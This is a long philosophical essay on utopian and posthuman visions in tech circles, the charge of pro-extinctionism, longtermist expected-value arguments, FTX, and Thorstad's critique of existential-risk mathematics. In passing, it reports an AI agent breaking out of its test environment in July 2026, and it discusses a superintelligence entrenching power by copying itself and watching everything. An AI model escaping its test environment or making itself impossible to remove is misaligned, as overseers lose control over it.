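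MacAskill rejects utopianism because earlier generations were confident about ideal societies that now look dreadful. He also rejects *protopianism*, the writer Kevin Kelly's name for solving the most urgent problems one by one, which Popper had called piecemeal engineering. Karnofsky comes close to this position when he says gradual improvement is a better way to choose a utopia than arguing about descriptions. MacAskill thinks superintelligence would bring too many huge problems at once to solve them one by one. Someone who deals only with the next problem can't easily decide whether to speed AI up to get cures sooner or slow it down to gain time for wisdom.

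MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs begins with goods that would help a society whatever it wanted, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and very little risk of catastrophe. These are a version for societies of what the political philosopher John Rawls called primary goods, which he proposed for individuals. MacAskill adds conditions for choosing well, such as keeping many futures possible and arranging public debate so that better arguments win over time. He therefore treats abundance as a means, while Altman often writes as if it were the goal.

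### Who does the imagining?

Torres has complained that people who write about humanity's long-term future hardly ever ask what it should look like from, say, Indigenous, Muslim or disabled people's perspectives. Barkett similarly worries about executives who picture the future on everyone's behalf. Viatopia partly addresses these concerns. Under it, nobody has to accept a picture of paradise from Oxford or San Francisco, and if MacAskill is wrong about what is valuable, later generations can overrule him.

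But the list of things meant to help any society favors some societies over others. An Amish community may not want much more technological capability, and some environmentalists would rather have less material production. Philosophers objected similarly to Rawls in the 1970s, arguing that wealth and wide choice are more useful to people with individualistic plans than to people who want a simple communal life. Keeping options open isn't neutral either. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that on some environmentalist views, settling other star systems would be a moral catastrophe. People who hold such views want that option closed, as do many who fear that digital minds will replace humanity.

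Another difficulty with MacAskill's comparison to a teenager, which resembles one in his *What We Owe the Future* (2022), is that humanity doesn't make decisions as a single person. A teenager who stays in school keeps her own options open, but the people who build a viatopia will be preparing choices for others, many of whom had no say in the preparations.

An open-ended goal answers the objection that a few people are imposing their utopia, but it only postpones the question of who will choose the destination. The question of who designs the waystation also becomes urgent, especially since MacAskill wants its institutions to be stable and hard for anyone to overturn.

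Postponing a choice can still be very valuable. The American constitution of 1787 left most questions to later generations and gave them a way to amend it, which they eventually used to abolish slavery and give women the vote. But no women or enslaved people helped write it, for twenty years it kept Congress from banning the import of slaves, and abolition took a civil war. If the people who will live in a viatopia can't help write its rules, they may have to wait as long to correct them.

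## Would there still be human beings in the promised future?

MacAskill wants to keep the destination open, and one possible destination is a world with no human beings in it. This possibility is central to Torres's case against the posthuman future. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) argues that many powerful people in Silicon Valley who say they want to prevent human extinction actually want our species to be replaced by something else. Torres calls this view *pro-extinctionism*.

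Torres cites a 2025 interview in which the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it, then said yes and explained that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Torres comments that twentieth-century eugenicists wanted some groups to dominate others within the species, whereas transhumanists like Thiel apparently want a new species to take over. Thiel would like to keep a body, but Torres uses the term *digital eugenics* for the hopes of people who would give up biology altogether, either by uploading their minds to computers or by building AIs to replace us.

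### Two kinds of extinction

Torres wrote in Salon (2023) that "human extinction" can mean at least six things. Two of them matter most here. In *terminal extinction*, Homo sapiens disappears forever. In *final extinction*, Homo sapiens disappears and leaves no successors. If the last human being died in 2300 while billions of digital minds descended from human designs lived on in computers around the Sun, that would be terminal extinction but not final extinction.

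Torres thinks that many people who warn about extinction care only about extinction that leaves no successors, and that they disguise this by counting whatever comes after us as "humanity". Bostrom's definition of existential risk gives this some support. In 2002 he defined it by the fate of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which need not be human, and in 2013 he added that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. But he said both openly, so it is unfair of Torres to call his usage a linguistic trick. Bostrom's definition of the worst outcomes also doesn't show that he is content with all the others.

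It is therefore necessary to look at what each person has said about Homo sapiens.

### Those who welcome a successor

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described a "postbiological" world. He wrote that the human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but that this would not be oblivion (quoted on organism.earth). In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he expected robots to reason like people between 2030 and 2040. Humanity would then have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself, depending on one's point of view. The machines would go on to turn "coarse physical nature" into "fine-grained purposeful thought", and he doesn't mention an exception for the Earth.

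Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has made "worthy successor" into a slogan. He means a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly let it, instead of humanity, determine the future of life. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues for this kind of replacement. He reasons that resources are finite and may at some point support better lives for artificial creatures than for human beings. It would then be kinder to have artificial children, so we should "engineer our extinction". "Pro-extinctionism" is an accurate name for this view. The argument depends on the assumption that we should produce the best lives we can, whoever lives them. You can reject that assumption if you think parents may prefer to have human children even if a machine would be happier.

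Richard Sutton is a more influential case, because he helped to invent reinforcement learning, the method of training AI by trial and reward. He set out a four-step argument in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel:

1. Nobody governs humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
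4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. He considers it the fourth great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life, and thinks people can choose whether to be proud of it or horrified by it. In the abstract of his February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

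Patel accepted the four steps but doubted that kinship with our successors should comfort us much. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that people would be alarmed to hand power to a generation of them. Sutton replied that most people have never had much say over who controls governments or atom bombs, and that humanity's record is poor. He also said that change should be voluntary and not "imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with inevitability, since nobody can volunteer for something that will happen whatever they decide. The fourth step is also doubtful. Physicists designed the atom bomb, but they don't run the countries that own it. A much larger gap in intelligence might matter more, though Sutton doesn't show that it would.

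Early effective accelerationists were more indifferent to humans than eager to replace them. Their 2022 *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and explicitly contrast this with transhumanism, which the accelerationists find too human-centered. They reason that the universe favors matter that captures more energy, so people should follow the "will of the universe" and help intelligence spread in whatever form spreads best. One reader replied with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because her body would return useful nutrients to the ecosystem. The reader's objection is right, because even if physics describes what tends to happen, that isn't a reason to help it happen.

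Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, may share Sutton's view. Torres quotes him as saying that digital life is the desirable next step in cosmic evolution, but the quoted sentence is Max Tegmark's summary of what Page argued at a party. Tegmark also reports that Page called Musk a "speciesist" for taking humanity's side. Yet the introduction to an interview with Torres, *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally*, lists Musk among those who see the replacement of humans as progress.

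Torres concludes that pro-extinctionism is closer to the mainstream of Silicon Valley than to the fringe. Besides the texts, the evidence is mainly anecdotal. The virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier says he meets many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humans, and that some of them consider it unethical to have a "bio baby". Faggella reports that researchers from all the top Western laboratories attended his symposium on worthy successors in June 2025. These reports show that the view exists inside the industry, but not how common it is, and some of Faggella's guests may have come to argue with him.

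### Are AIs our descendants?

In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), the economist and former AI researcher Robin Hanson argues that future AIs will literally be our descendants, and that people are wrong to see them as rivals. He uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behavior of a person and their descendants, and says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. In his view, people are now giving AIs a tendency to express and value things like laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty, which those AIs will pass on to the AIs they help build. Because natural selection favors creatures that favor their descendants, even very strange ones, he thinks fighting AIs would be "a huge evolutionary mistake".

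Hanson compares people who would stop AI to someone who wants to ban leaving the Earth. This person reasons that space is much bigger, so the people out there will eventually dominate and may even kill everyone who stayed behind. Hanson thinks it makes no sense to be hostile to one kind of descendant before any of them exist.

Hanson's definition of a descendant is very broad. In his sense, a conqueror who killed everyone in a city but kept its laws and music would be passing on the city's genes, which would give its people little reason to accept being killed. The fact that natural selection favors an outcome isn't a moral reason to want it either, or we would have a moral reason to avoid contraception. Parents can love a child who turns out very differently from them and still object to being killed by that child.

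It is also unclear whether AIs will inherit a love of liberty or only an ability to write well about it. In 2023, Hanson took reassurance from frequent testing and from his belief that AI was at least decades from replacing people at most jobs. The testing is less reassuring now that the OpenAI agent has broken out of its test environment, in July 2026, and AI has advanced quickly enough to make "decades" doubtful.

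Hanson's argument doesn't contradict Torres. If AIs are our descendants, their survival would prevent final extinction, but Homo sapiens could still disappear, and Hanson gives people a reason to mind that less.

### Do new forms of life have to displace old ones?

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, argues that our species need not disappear. In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) reviews Becker's *More Everything Forever* and *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), in which the critic Adam Kirsch pairs transhumanists with environmentalists who would like people to vanish. His main point is that Kirsch, like many futurists, assumes that a new step in evolution wipes out the one before. Ćirković doesn't address Torres, but this point also applies to the charge of pro-extinctionism.

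New forms of life have often arisen without eliminating older ones. Microbes that use oxygen didn't eliminate those that live without it. Bacteria found new places to live after cells with nuclei evolved, and birds diversified alongside mammals. Ćirković adds that most living transhumanists don't consider the extinction of ordinary humans necessary, unavoidable or desirable.

This is a good answer to anyone who infers that people must disappear merely because AI is "the next step", but it is less reassuring about what would happen in practice. Microbes that can't tolerate oxygen survive mainly where it doesn't reach, such as in deep mud and animals' guts. A species can fare much worse when far stronger newcomers want something it has. Polynesian settlers reached New Zealand in about 1300, and within roughly 150 years all nine species of moa, large flightless birds that were good to eat, were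 extinct.

Coexistence therefore depends on who has power and what they want. Resources needn't be an obstacle, since less than a billionth of the Sun's light falls on the Earth, and a civilization could leave our planet untouched and still use almost all of that light. But Yudkowsky pointed out in 2024 that a man with $170 billion won't give you $77 merely because it is a similarly tiny share of his fortune. People will keep the Earth only if somebody with power wants them to or if they can insist on it themselves, and they could gradually lose the power to insist even if no AI ever attacked them. Shiller's argument would give successors a reason to take the Earth's share of sunlight too, if it could support better lives than ours.

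Ćirković quotes Hanson to dispel fears of AI, but Hanson promises kinship without promising that people will survive. Ćirković also says that a future without anyone of our biological form could still contain our values. Torres complains that people in these circles would settle for such a future.

### Would an upload be the same person?

Others on Torres's list hope to become the successors themselves. In a 2017 blog post called "The Merge", Altman guessed that humans would either start up digital intelligence and then fade away, or merge with it. He preferred the merge, but described it so loosely that it could mean electrodes in the brain or a close friendship with a chatbot. Torres reports that he signed up with the startup Nectome to have his brain preserved for uploading. Kurzweil expects people to connect their brains to computers and gradually become mostly nonbiological. He regards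 the result as still human because he defines humans as the species that seeks to exceed its limits. Under that definition, humanity would lose nothing essential if Homo sapiens disappeared.

The hope has spread beyond the founders. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner where the host congratulated his guests on being the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, since people could upload their consciousness instead.

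A person with an implant is still a human being, so that kind of merge doesn't threaten the species. But Torres and the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci think uploading wouldn't preserve the person, and Pigliucci calls it a technologically sophisticated form of suicide. Brennan replies that an upload with your memories and values may be you.

Suppose a machine scans Anna's brain in complete detail, destroying it in the process, and runs the result on a computer. The mind that wakes up remembers Anna's childhood, loves her husband and wants to finish her novel. According to *psychological* theories of personal identity, a person survives if enough of her memories, character and intentions continue, so Anna has survived. According to *biological* theories, Anna was a living organism, so she died during the scan, and the mind on the computer is wrong to believe that it is Anna.

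Torres argues against the psychological answer by pointing out that an operator could run two copies, one in France and one in China. If both were Anna, she would be in two places at once, and if one died, she would be both alive and dead. Torres concludes that selves can't be duplicated, so nobody can upload herself.

The argument shows that two copies can't both be Anna, but it doesn't show that a single upload isn't Anna. When an amoeba divides, the two resulting amoebas can't both be the original, yet nobody concludes that an undivided amoeba fails to survive from one day to the next. A defender of the psychological theory could say that Anna survives as long as there is only one upload. But Anna's survival in France would then depend on whether somebody had started another copy in China. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that identity isn't what matters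 in such cases. In his view, we should care about whether our memories, character and plans continue, and having two people continue them is nothing like dying.

Brennan's reply is therefore defensible, but it depends on a theory that many philosophers reject. No experiment could settle the question, because the upload would sincerely report that the procedure had worked even if Anna was dead. Nobody knows whether the upload would be conscious, either. If uploads felt nothing and everyone uploaded, no one would be left to enjoy the future.

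Even if Brennan is right, everyone could survive uploading and Homo sapiens would still go extinct. Whether this would be a loss is a separate question. A language can die out because all its speakers freely choose another one, and some people will regret that even though nobody was harmed.

### Those who want people to choose

Yudkowsky is the hardest to classify. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (Truthdig, October 2025), Torres says that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hides their hope that people will eventually build superintelligence. Their institute did write in 2024 that it would be tragic never to build smarter-than-human systems, but that people should build them only once they know how to do so safely.

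Torres also quotes Yudkowsky as telling Faggella that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only reliable way to get godlike superintelligences that care about each other and have fun, "I would ultimately make that trade-off". Yudkowsky insists that people do not face this choice. Torres reports this caveat but then says Yudkowsky would make the trade "happily", which Yudkowsky didn't say. Still, anyone who thinks that people alive now have a right not to be sacrificed should find his answer disturbing.

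Torres also quotes a 2023 podcast in which Yudkowsky imagined "beings of light" living in computers powered by the Sun and suggested that people might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and keep it as a park. Torres takes this to mean eliminating humans. But Yudkowsky had just predicted that if humans are alive in such a future, superintelligences will be treating them very well. He also saw a case for letting existing people choose eternal youth without upgrading their brains.

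He was much less liberal about future children. He questioned whether it would be ethical to have a human child when a transhuman one was possible, and compared this to deliberately having "a very crippled child". He added that he had friends who strongly disagreed, a remark that Torres's quotation omits. If everyone shared his doubts, our species would stop reproducing and consist of a fixed number of ageless people. This would not involve killing anyone, but the comparison ranks possible children by ability, so Torres has good reason to be reminded of eugenics.

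Torres argues that our species would die out whether or not people could control a superintelligence. They agree with Yudkowsky that an uncontrolled one would probably kill everyone, though they don't think anyone is close to building one. They say a controlled one would bring about the posthuman utopia. That doesn't follow, because people who controlled a superintelligence could tell it to cure diseases and leave the species alone. Torres doubts that control is possible and wants a permanent ban. Yudkowsky also wants to halt AI research, and would rather make people smarter first. He discussed this idea with Faggella in *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*.

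Bostrom puts more weight on choice. In a 2005 paper on posthuman dignity, he defended people's freedom to enhance themselves or not, and argued that humans and posthumans could both have dignity. In his "Letter from Utopia", he supposes that the reader will live to become posthuman. Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, titled its 2024 interview with him "AGI That Saves Room for Us".

A right to remain human could be worth little. If uploaded workers could do a year's work in a week and needed no food or housing, people who refused to upload might have no way to earn a living. They would need land or an income that nobody could take from them, as well as the right to remain human.

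### What Torres thinks is wrong with extinction

Some critics reply that Torres is in no position to accuse anyone of favoring extinction. *Human Extinction* distinguishes the process of *going* extinct from the state of *being* extinct, and Torres leans toward what they call the equivalence view, that extinction is bad only insofar as the way it comes about is bad. On this view, if everyone freely decided to have no children and nobody suffered as a result, the absence of people afterward would not be a further tragedy. Longtermists usually think the loss of all future generations would be by far the worst part of extinction.

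So Torres doesn't think an empty world would be bad in itself, yet calls people pro-extinction even when they would do almost anything to prevent one. This is odd but not hypocritical, because Torres doesn't want humanity to die out, and almost any realistic way for that to happen would involve death and suffering on an enormous scale. But in the Truthdig article, Torres also says that we should value our species "as an end in itself". That is hard to reconcile with the equivalence view, because if the species has value of its own, even a gentle end would be a loss.

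If Torres keeps to the equivalence view, they have to object that people will die or be forced out, since the disappearance of Homo sapiens isn't enough by itself. That objection applies to Shiller if he would engineer extinction without everyone's consent, and to Faggella if his successor would take power from people who didn't want to give it up. It also applies to Moravec, who forecasts usurpation without regret, and to the early accelerationists, who give humans no special claim to a place in the future in their notes. Sutton welcomes succession too, but he insists that change be voluntary, which would rule out the forms Torres has most reason to fear.

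The charge fits Altman and Kurzweil much less well. If uploading kills people, they are mistaken about how to survive, but they aren't in favor of dying. Bostrom accepts that our species might end but wants people to have a choice. Yudkowsky would accept humanity's sacrifice only in a hypothetical case, and the policy he campaigns for is meant to keep everyone alive. The charge doesn't apply to people who want AI only for cures or cheaper houses, since neither requires anyone to stop being human.

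## Does the vision justify sacrificing people alive now?

Torres makes another moral charge, and it applies even to people who want our species to survive. If the future could hold enough happy lives, a short calculation might seem to justify neglecting or harming people alive today to protect that future.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, supposed that the Earth would stay habitable for another billion years and support at least a billion people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives, even without settlers in space or digital minds. He then considered cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸:

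10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

The result is a hundred million lives *in expectation*, meaning averaged over all possible outcomes. The action would almost certainly make no difference, but it has a one in a hundred million chance of saving the whole future. Measured by expected lives saved, it does a hundred times as much good as saving a million people for certain.

The multiplication is correct, but the conclusion depends on giving full weight to a tiny probability and counting people who are never born as a loss comparable to people who die. It also depends on the assumption that humanity will probably survive for the rest of its billion years if it escapes this one danger.

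### What such numbers might excuse

Torres defended longtermism in a book in 2017, but four years later called it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today" in "Against longtermism", an essay published in Aeon in October 2021. A MetaFilter discussion of the essay that year, *mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life*, takes its title from Bostrom's description of disasters such as the world wars from the perspective of humankind as a whole.

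Torres also imagines a choice between two buttons. One saves a billion people from electrocution, and the other slightly lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the second button does more good if it lowers the risk by more than one hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. Torres infers that longtermists should be willing to neglect or even harm people now, and asks what could be "off the table" when the end is paradise.

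Neglecting people is a different charge from harming them. A donor who funds AI safety research instead of malaria nets lets people die, but so does a donor who gives to an opera house. Killing people or stealing from them is much harder to excuse. In *Against longtermism*, a 2020 essay with the same title as Torres's, the blogger vmasrani worried mainly about neglect, because numbers this large could justify diverting money from any other charity.

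*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* accuses Torres of quoting Bostrom selectively. Torres cites Bostrom's statement that priorities one to four should all be to reduce existential risk, but leaves out the opening words, which limit the claim to standard utilitarians, who think the right act is whichever produces the most well-being. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom likewise offered his rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe as a guide for "utilitarian concerns", and called it a rule of thumb at best. So it is unfair to suggest that Bostrom thought nothing else mattered. But some people are utilitarians, and the qualification gives them no reason to avoid sacrificing people alive now.

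Karl Popper objected more broadly to sacrificing people for a perfect society. In his 1947 lecture "Utopia and Violence", he argued that anyone who wants to build an ideal society must first decide what it looks like, and that people have no scientific way to settle disagreements about ultimate ends. Utopians with rival blueprints must therefore persuade or crush each other. Building the society also takes so long that people may change their minds about it, and the builders must then suppress these doubts too or admit that the earlier sacrifices were for nothing. Popper recommended fighting definite evils, such as hunger and disease, and thought that no generation should suffer for the sake of later ones.

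This is a good argument against people who are certain what the posthuman future should look like. It is weaker against people who only want to prevent extinction, since extinction is a definite evil that people can oppose without sharing an ideal. MacAskill also refuses to fix the final goal. But a large enough number of future lives can have much the same effect as a fixed goal. If 10¹⁶ lives depend on a policy, anyone who delays it can look like a threat to all of them.

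### The limits that Greaves and MacAskill set

MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves have made the most careful case for giving the far future priority. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are those that are nearly the best for the far future, and that most of the good they do lies there. By "far future" they mean everything after about a century from now. They compare ways of spending money with malaria nets, which save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. How well the alternatives do depends on how many future lives they expect:

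| Lives saved, on average, per $100 | If 10²⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making superintelligence safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the smallest estimate of future lives, which leaves out space settlement and digital minds, malaria nets save more lives per dollar than work on asteroids or pandemics. Only work on AI saves more than the nets, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for its figures. They assume that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, and that a well-spent $1 billion would remove 1% of that risk. If both percentages were 0.001% and the future held 10¹⁴ lives, AI work would save only 0.001 lives per $100, far fewer than the nets. They think such pessimism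 would be unreasonable, but they list these estimates among the weakest points in their case.

Greaves and MacAskill reject the inference that worries Torres. They compare near-term benefits with the far-future benefits available without net harm to people in the near future. They say people ought to choose a nearly best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor and no serious *side-constraint* forbids it. A side-constraint is a moral rule, such as the ban on torture, that limits what people may do even for good results. In a footnote, they argue that the good effects of the French Revolution would not justify the guillotine, because such serious rules may be close to absolute and because there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of good. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

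The first version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, from 2019, was less careful. Its abstract, which *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism” (Greaves & MacAskill)* reproduces, suggested that decision-makers could often "simply ignore shorter-run effects". According to Andreas Mogensen's *Staking our future*, it also relied on the principle that moral constraints "tend to be insignificant in comparison" when the stakes are high. The revised version came out a few months before Torres's essay, so Torres was attacking a position that its defenders had held but had since partly abandoned.

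The revised limits may still be too weak. Many philosophers are *moderate* deontologists, who think people must obey moral rules unless breaking one would prevent a great enough disaster. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* points out that, on this view, even the most serious constraints can be overridden. Suppose you may kill an innocent person to save a million others. If 10¹⁶ future lives count in full, a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving them is worth a million lives in expectation, so even so small a chance would justify the killing. To avoid this conclusion, a moderate deontologist has to discount tiny probabilities or give less weight to people who may never exist.

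### Tiny chances and other moral views

Greaves and MacAskill take the worry about tiny probabilities seriously. They describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but if you take it, a thousand people will almost certainly die for nothing. Philosophers call a theory that requires such gambles *fanatical*.

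Avoiding fanaticism is difficult too. Imagine a series of gambles, each with a much bigger prize than the one before but a very slightly lower chance of winning. If you never accept the last gamble over the first, at some step you must refuse a bigger prize, however big, because the chance of winning it is very slightly lower. Greaves and MacAskill add that a government wouldn't face such long odds, since they think spending $1 billion on AI safety would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. By similar reasoning, a donor who gave $10,000 might change the risk by one in ten billion. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively accept the expected-value answer, but concede that this is one of the points where their argument is most likely to fail.

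Other people object to adding up small benefits across huge numbers of people. If you could either save one person from drowning or improve a billion people's chances of survival by one in a hundred million each, the second option would save ten lives on average. Some philosophers think you should save the drowning person anyway, because nobody else has nearly as much at stake. *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views* (Heikkinen, 2022) argues that strong longtermism conflicts with a range of such views. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a British man deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could also offer only a tiny benefit to any other person, and it would still have been his duty to fight. They admit, though, that fighting wouldn't have required him to leave many identifiable people to die.

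People who are unsure which of these views is right might multiply the stakes under each view by how likely they think it is. Even 1% confidence in Bostrom's calculation may then be enough to outweigh the other views. Bostrom has suggested imagining a *moral parliament* in which each view gets delegates in proportion to its plausibility and the delegates have to bargain. A longtermist minority could then win some spending on AI safety but couldn't approve a massacre. The parliament is only a metaphor, and philosophers disagree about its voting rules, but it describes how sensible people often handle moral doubt.

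### How believers behave

Brennan thinks Torres is really objecting to analytic moral philosophy, which is full of repugnant thought experiments, such as whether to save one child or ten embryos from a burning building. Studies by Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel suggest that ethicists mostly ignore their conclusions in their own lives. Effective altruists and Rationalists are unusual because they act on some of these conclusions, and Brennan concedes that the danger comes from doing so.

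People in these communities talk of "getting off the crazy train", meaning refusing to follow an argument once it leads to a monstrous conclusion. Brennan admits that they find it hard to say why they get off where they do. But even a utilitarian has a good reason to get off before genocide, because anyone who concludes that mass murder would slightly reduce the risk of extinction is much more likely to be mistaken than right.

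AI safety advocates also rarely rely on one-in-a-billion chances. Most of them think AI could plausibly kill everyone within decades, which would be a reason to act even if nobody cared about the far future. Large effective altruist funders such as Open Philanthropy split their money between causes that help people now and causes aimed at the future. Greaves herself has since written about the limits of the argument. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, she and Tarsney distinguish the modest form of longtermism that the standard arguments support from a stronger form in which the far future determines the value of nearly every choice.

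Brennan also argues that people already make sacrifices for future generations. Higher fuel prices hurt a driver choosing between dinner and the gas to get to work, but they may help keep an island above water a century from now. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, puts the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe at about one in a thousand. Brennan thinks this risk would make a longtermist consider temporarily banning airplanes, and that the only reason longtermists don't campaign for a ban is that they expect greater danger from other sources, such as AI.

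Climate policy is a good answer to anyone who thinks that future people don't count, but it is less useful for defending Bostrom's calculation. Most supporters of a carbon tax want to spare future people floods and famines, and assume that those people will exist. They needn't believe that failing to create a person is a loss comparable to a death, but most of the hundred million lives in Bostrom's calculation count as losses only on that belief. Greaves and MacAskill reply that any serious climate policy also changes who will be born, because it changes when and whether couples meet. That is true, but people can support a policy because it makes future lives better without thinking that there ought to be more of them.

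### What FTX shows

Sam Bankman-Fried is the hardest case for Brennan's defense. He worked at the trading firm Jane Street to earn money to give away, became extremely rich from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and set up a fund for longtermist projects. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, about $8 billion of its customers' money was missing, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

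Bankman-Fried seems to have reasoned much as Torres feared. In March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying the world. Bankman-Fried was willing to take the bet repeatedly. After ten rounds, the expected value would be 22% higher, but the world would have about a 1 in 840 chance of surviving. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, testified at his trial that he didn't think rules against lying and stealing fit into his utilitarianism.

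Bankman-Fried's case shows that a celebrated effective altruist can think in this way and do enormous harm, but not that longtermism caused the fraud. He also used customers' money for property, political donations and his trading firm's debts, and plenty of people in cryptocurrency have committed fraud without any interest in the far future. After the collapse he told the journalist Kelsey Piper that a lot of his talk about ethics had been a front, although someone in his position may have had reasons to say so even if it wasn't true.

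Brennan notes that effective altruists universally condemned Bankman-Fried's fraud, and that 80,000 Hours has consistently advised people against taking harmful jobs. But it was easy to condemn him after he had been caught and had no more money to give, so a better test is how people treated him before then. Time magazine reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned several of the movement's leaders about his conduct years earlier. The leaders apparently did too little in response. That is a serious failure of judgment, though museums and universities have made the same mistake with donors who had no connection to longtermism.

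The case also supports the argument for firm rules. The fraud ruined customers, closed the longtermist fund and damaged the movement's reputation. Even someone who cared only about the far future would therefore have had good reasons not to steal, but a person calculating alone can easily miss them.

### Where the vast numbers come from

The objections so far have been ethical. The philosopher David Thorstad is willing to count future people in full and accept expected value, but he objects to Bostrom's calculation for a different reason. His paper *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* opens with the passage about the hundred million lives. *High risk, low reward*, also by Thorstad, shows how much the figure depends on what happens after the present danger has passed.

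Suppose that every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. People have a chance of 1 − *r* of surviving this century, (1 − *r*)² of surviving the next one as well, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

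Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survivors get this century, worth *v*, and then a future worth V, which together come to *v*/*r*. The gain is

fr × v/r = fv

When *r* is higher, there is more danger to remove, but the survivors can also expect to die out sooner, and these two effects cancel. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%. Even eliminating it would gain only one century.

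This greatly changes Bostrom's result. Suppose each century contains ten billion lives and the risk is 20% per century. Cutting the risk by one millionth of a percentage point then saves 500 lives in expectation, compared with Bostrom's figure of a hundred million. For the expected number of future lives to reach 10¹⁶ at ten billion a century, people would have to keep the risk down to about one in a million per century, indefinitely.

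Thorstad tries several assumptions that might support the larger figure. Even if each century is worth more than the last, so that the tenth from now is worth ten times as much as this one, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth still gains only half a century. Cutting the risk by 90% in *every* future century would gain 45 centuries, but hardly anything people do now could have such a lasting effect.

What works best is the *time of perils* hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon fall steeply and stay low. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the idea. The following figures give the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by 10% if the risk is 20% per century until the dangerous period ends:

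| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The danger therefore has to end soon, and the later risk has to be tiny. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds no detailed argument that it will become wise enough. For example, several countries have at least 5% of the world's population. If one of them began to care equally about everyone, it would have at most twenty times as many people to protect, and Thorstad thinks the risk has to fall by much more than that. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that richer societies will spend more on safety because extra consumption matters less to them. Thorstad replies that new technology causes most of the danger, and that even safety technology can be dangerous, since a system that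 can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it.

### A safe superintelligence as the way out

Thorstad mentions that the dangerous period might also end if an advanced AI brought civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks, but sets this possibility aside as too complicated for the paper. Bostrom discussed it in 2014, and he still expects a superintelligence that shared human aims to help people avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. Greaves and MacAskill think a superintelligence in power could stay there for as long as civilization lasted, because it could copy itself and watch everything. They present this mainly as a danger, though a well-meaning superintelligence would be just as hard to remove.

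The ethical argument often depends on the promise of AGI. The future is enormously valuable if people can make it extremely safe, and many longtermists expect a safe superintelligence to do that. Someone who doubts that such a system is possible, as some critics of AGI do, should also doubt the largest estimates of the future's value. Without those estimates, preventing extinction could still be very important, since it would save eight billion people, but it wouldn't obviously outweigh everything else.

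This is also why longtermists can want superintelligence as much as they fear it. But even with a safe one, keeping the risk at one in a million per century would require somebody or something to stop every dangerous experiment and every war for longer than our species has existed. People who disliked that authority might have no way to get rid of it.

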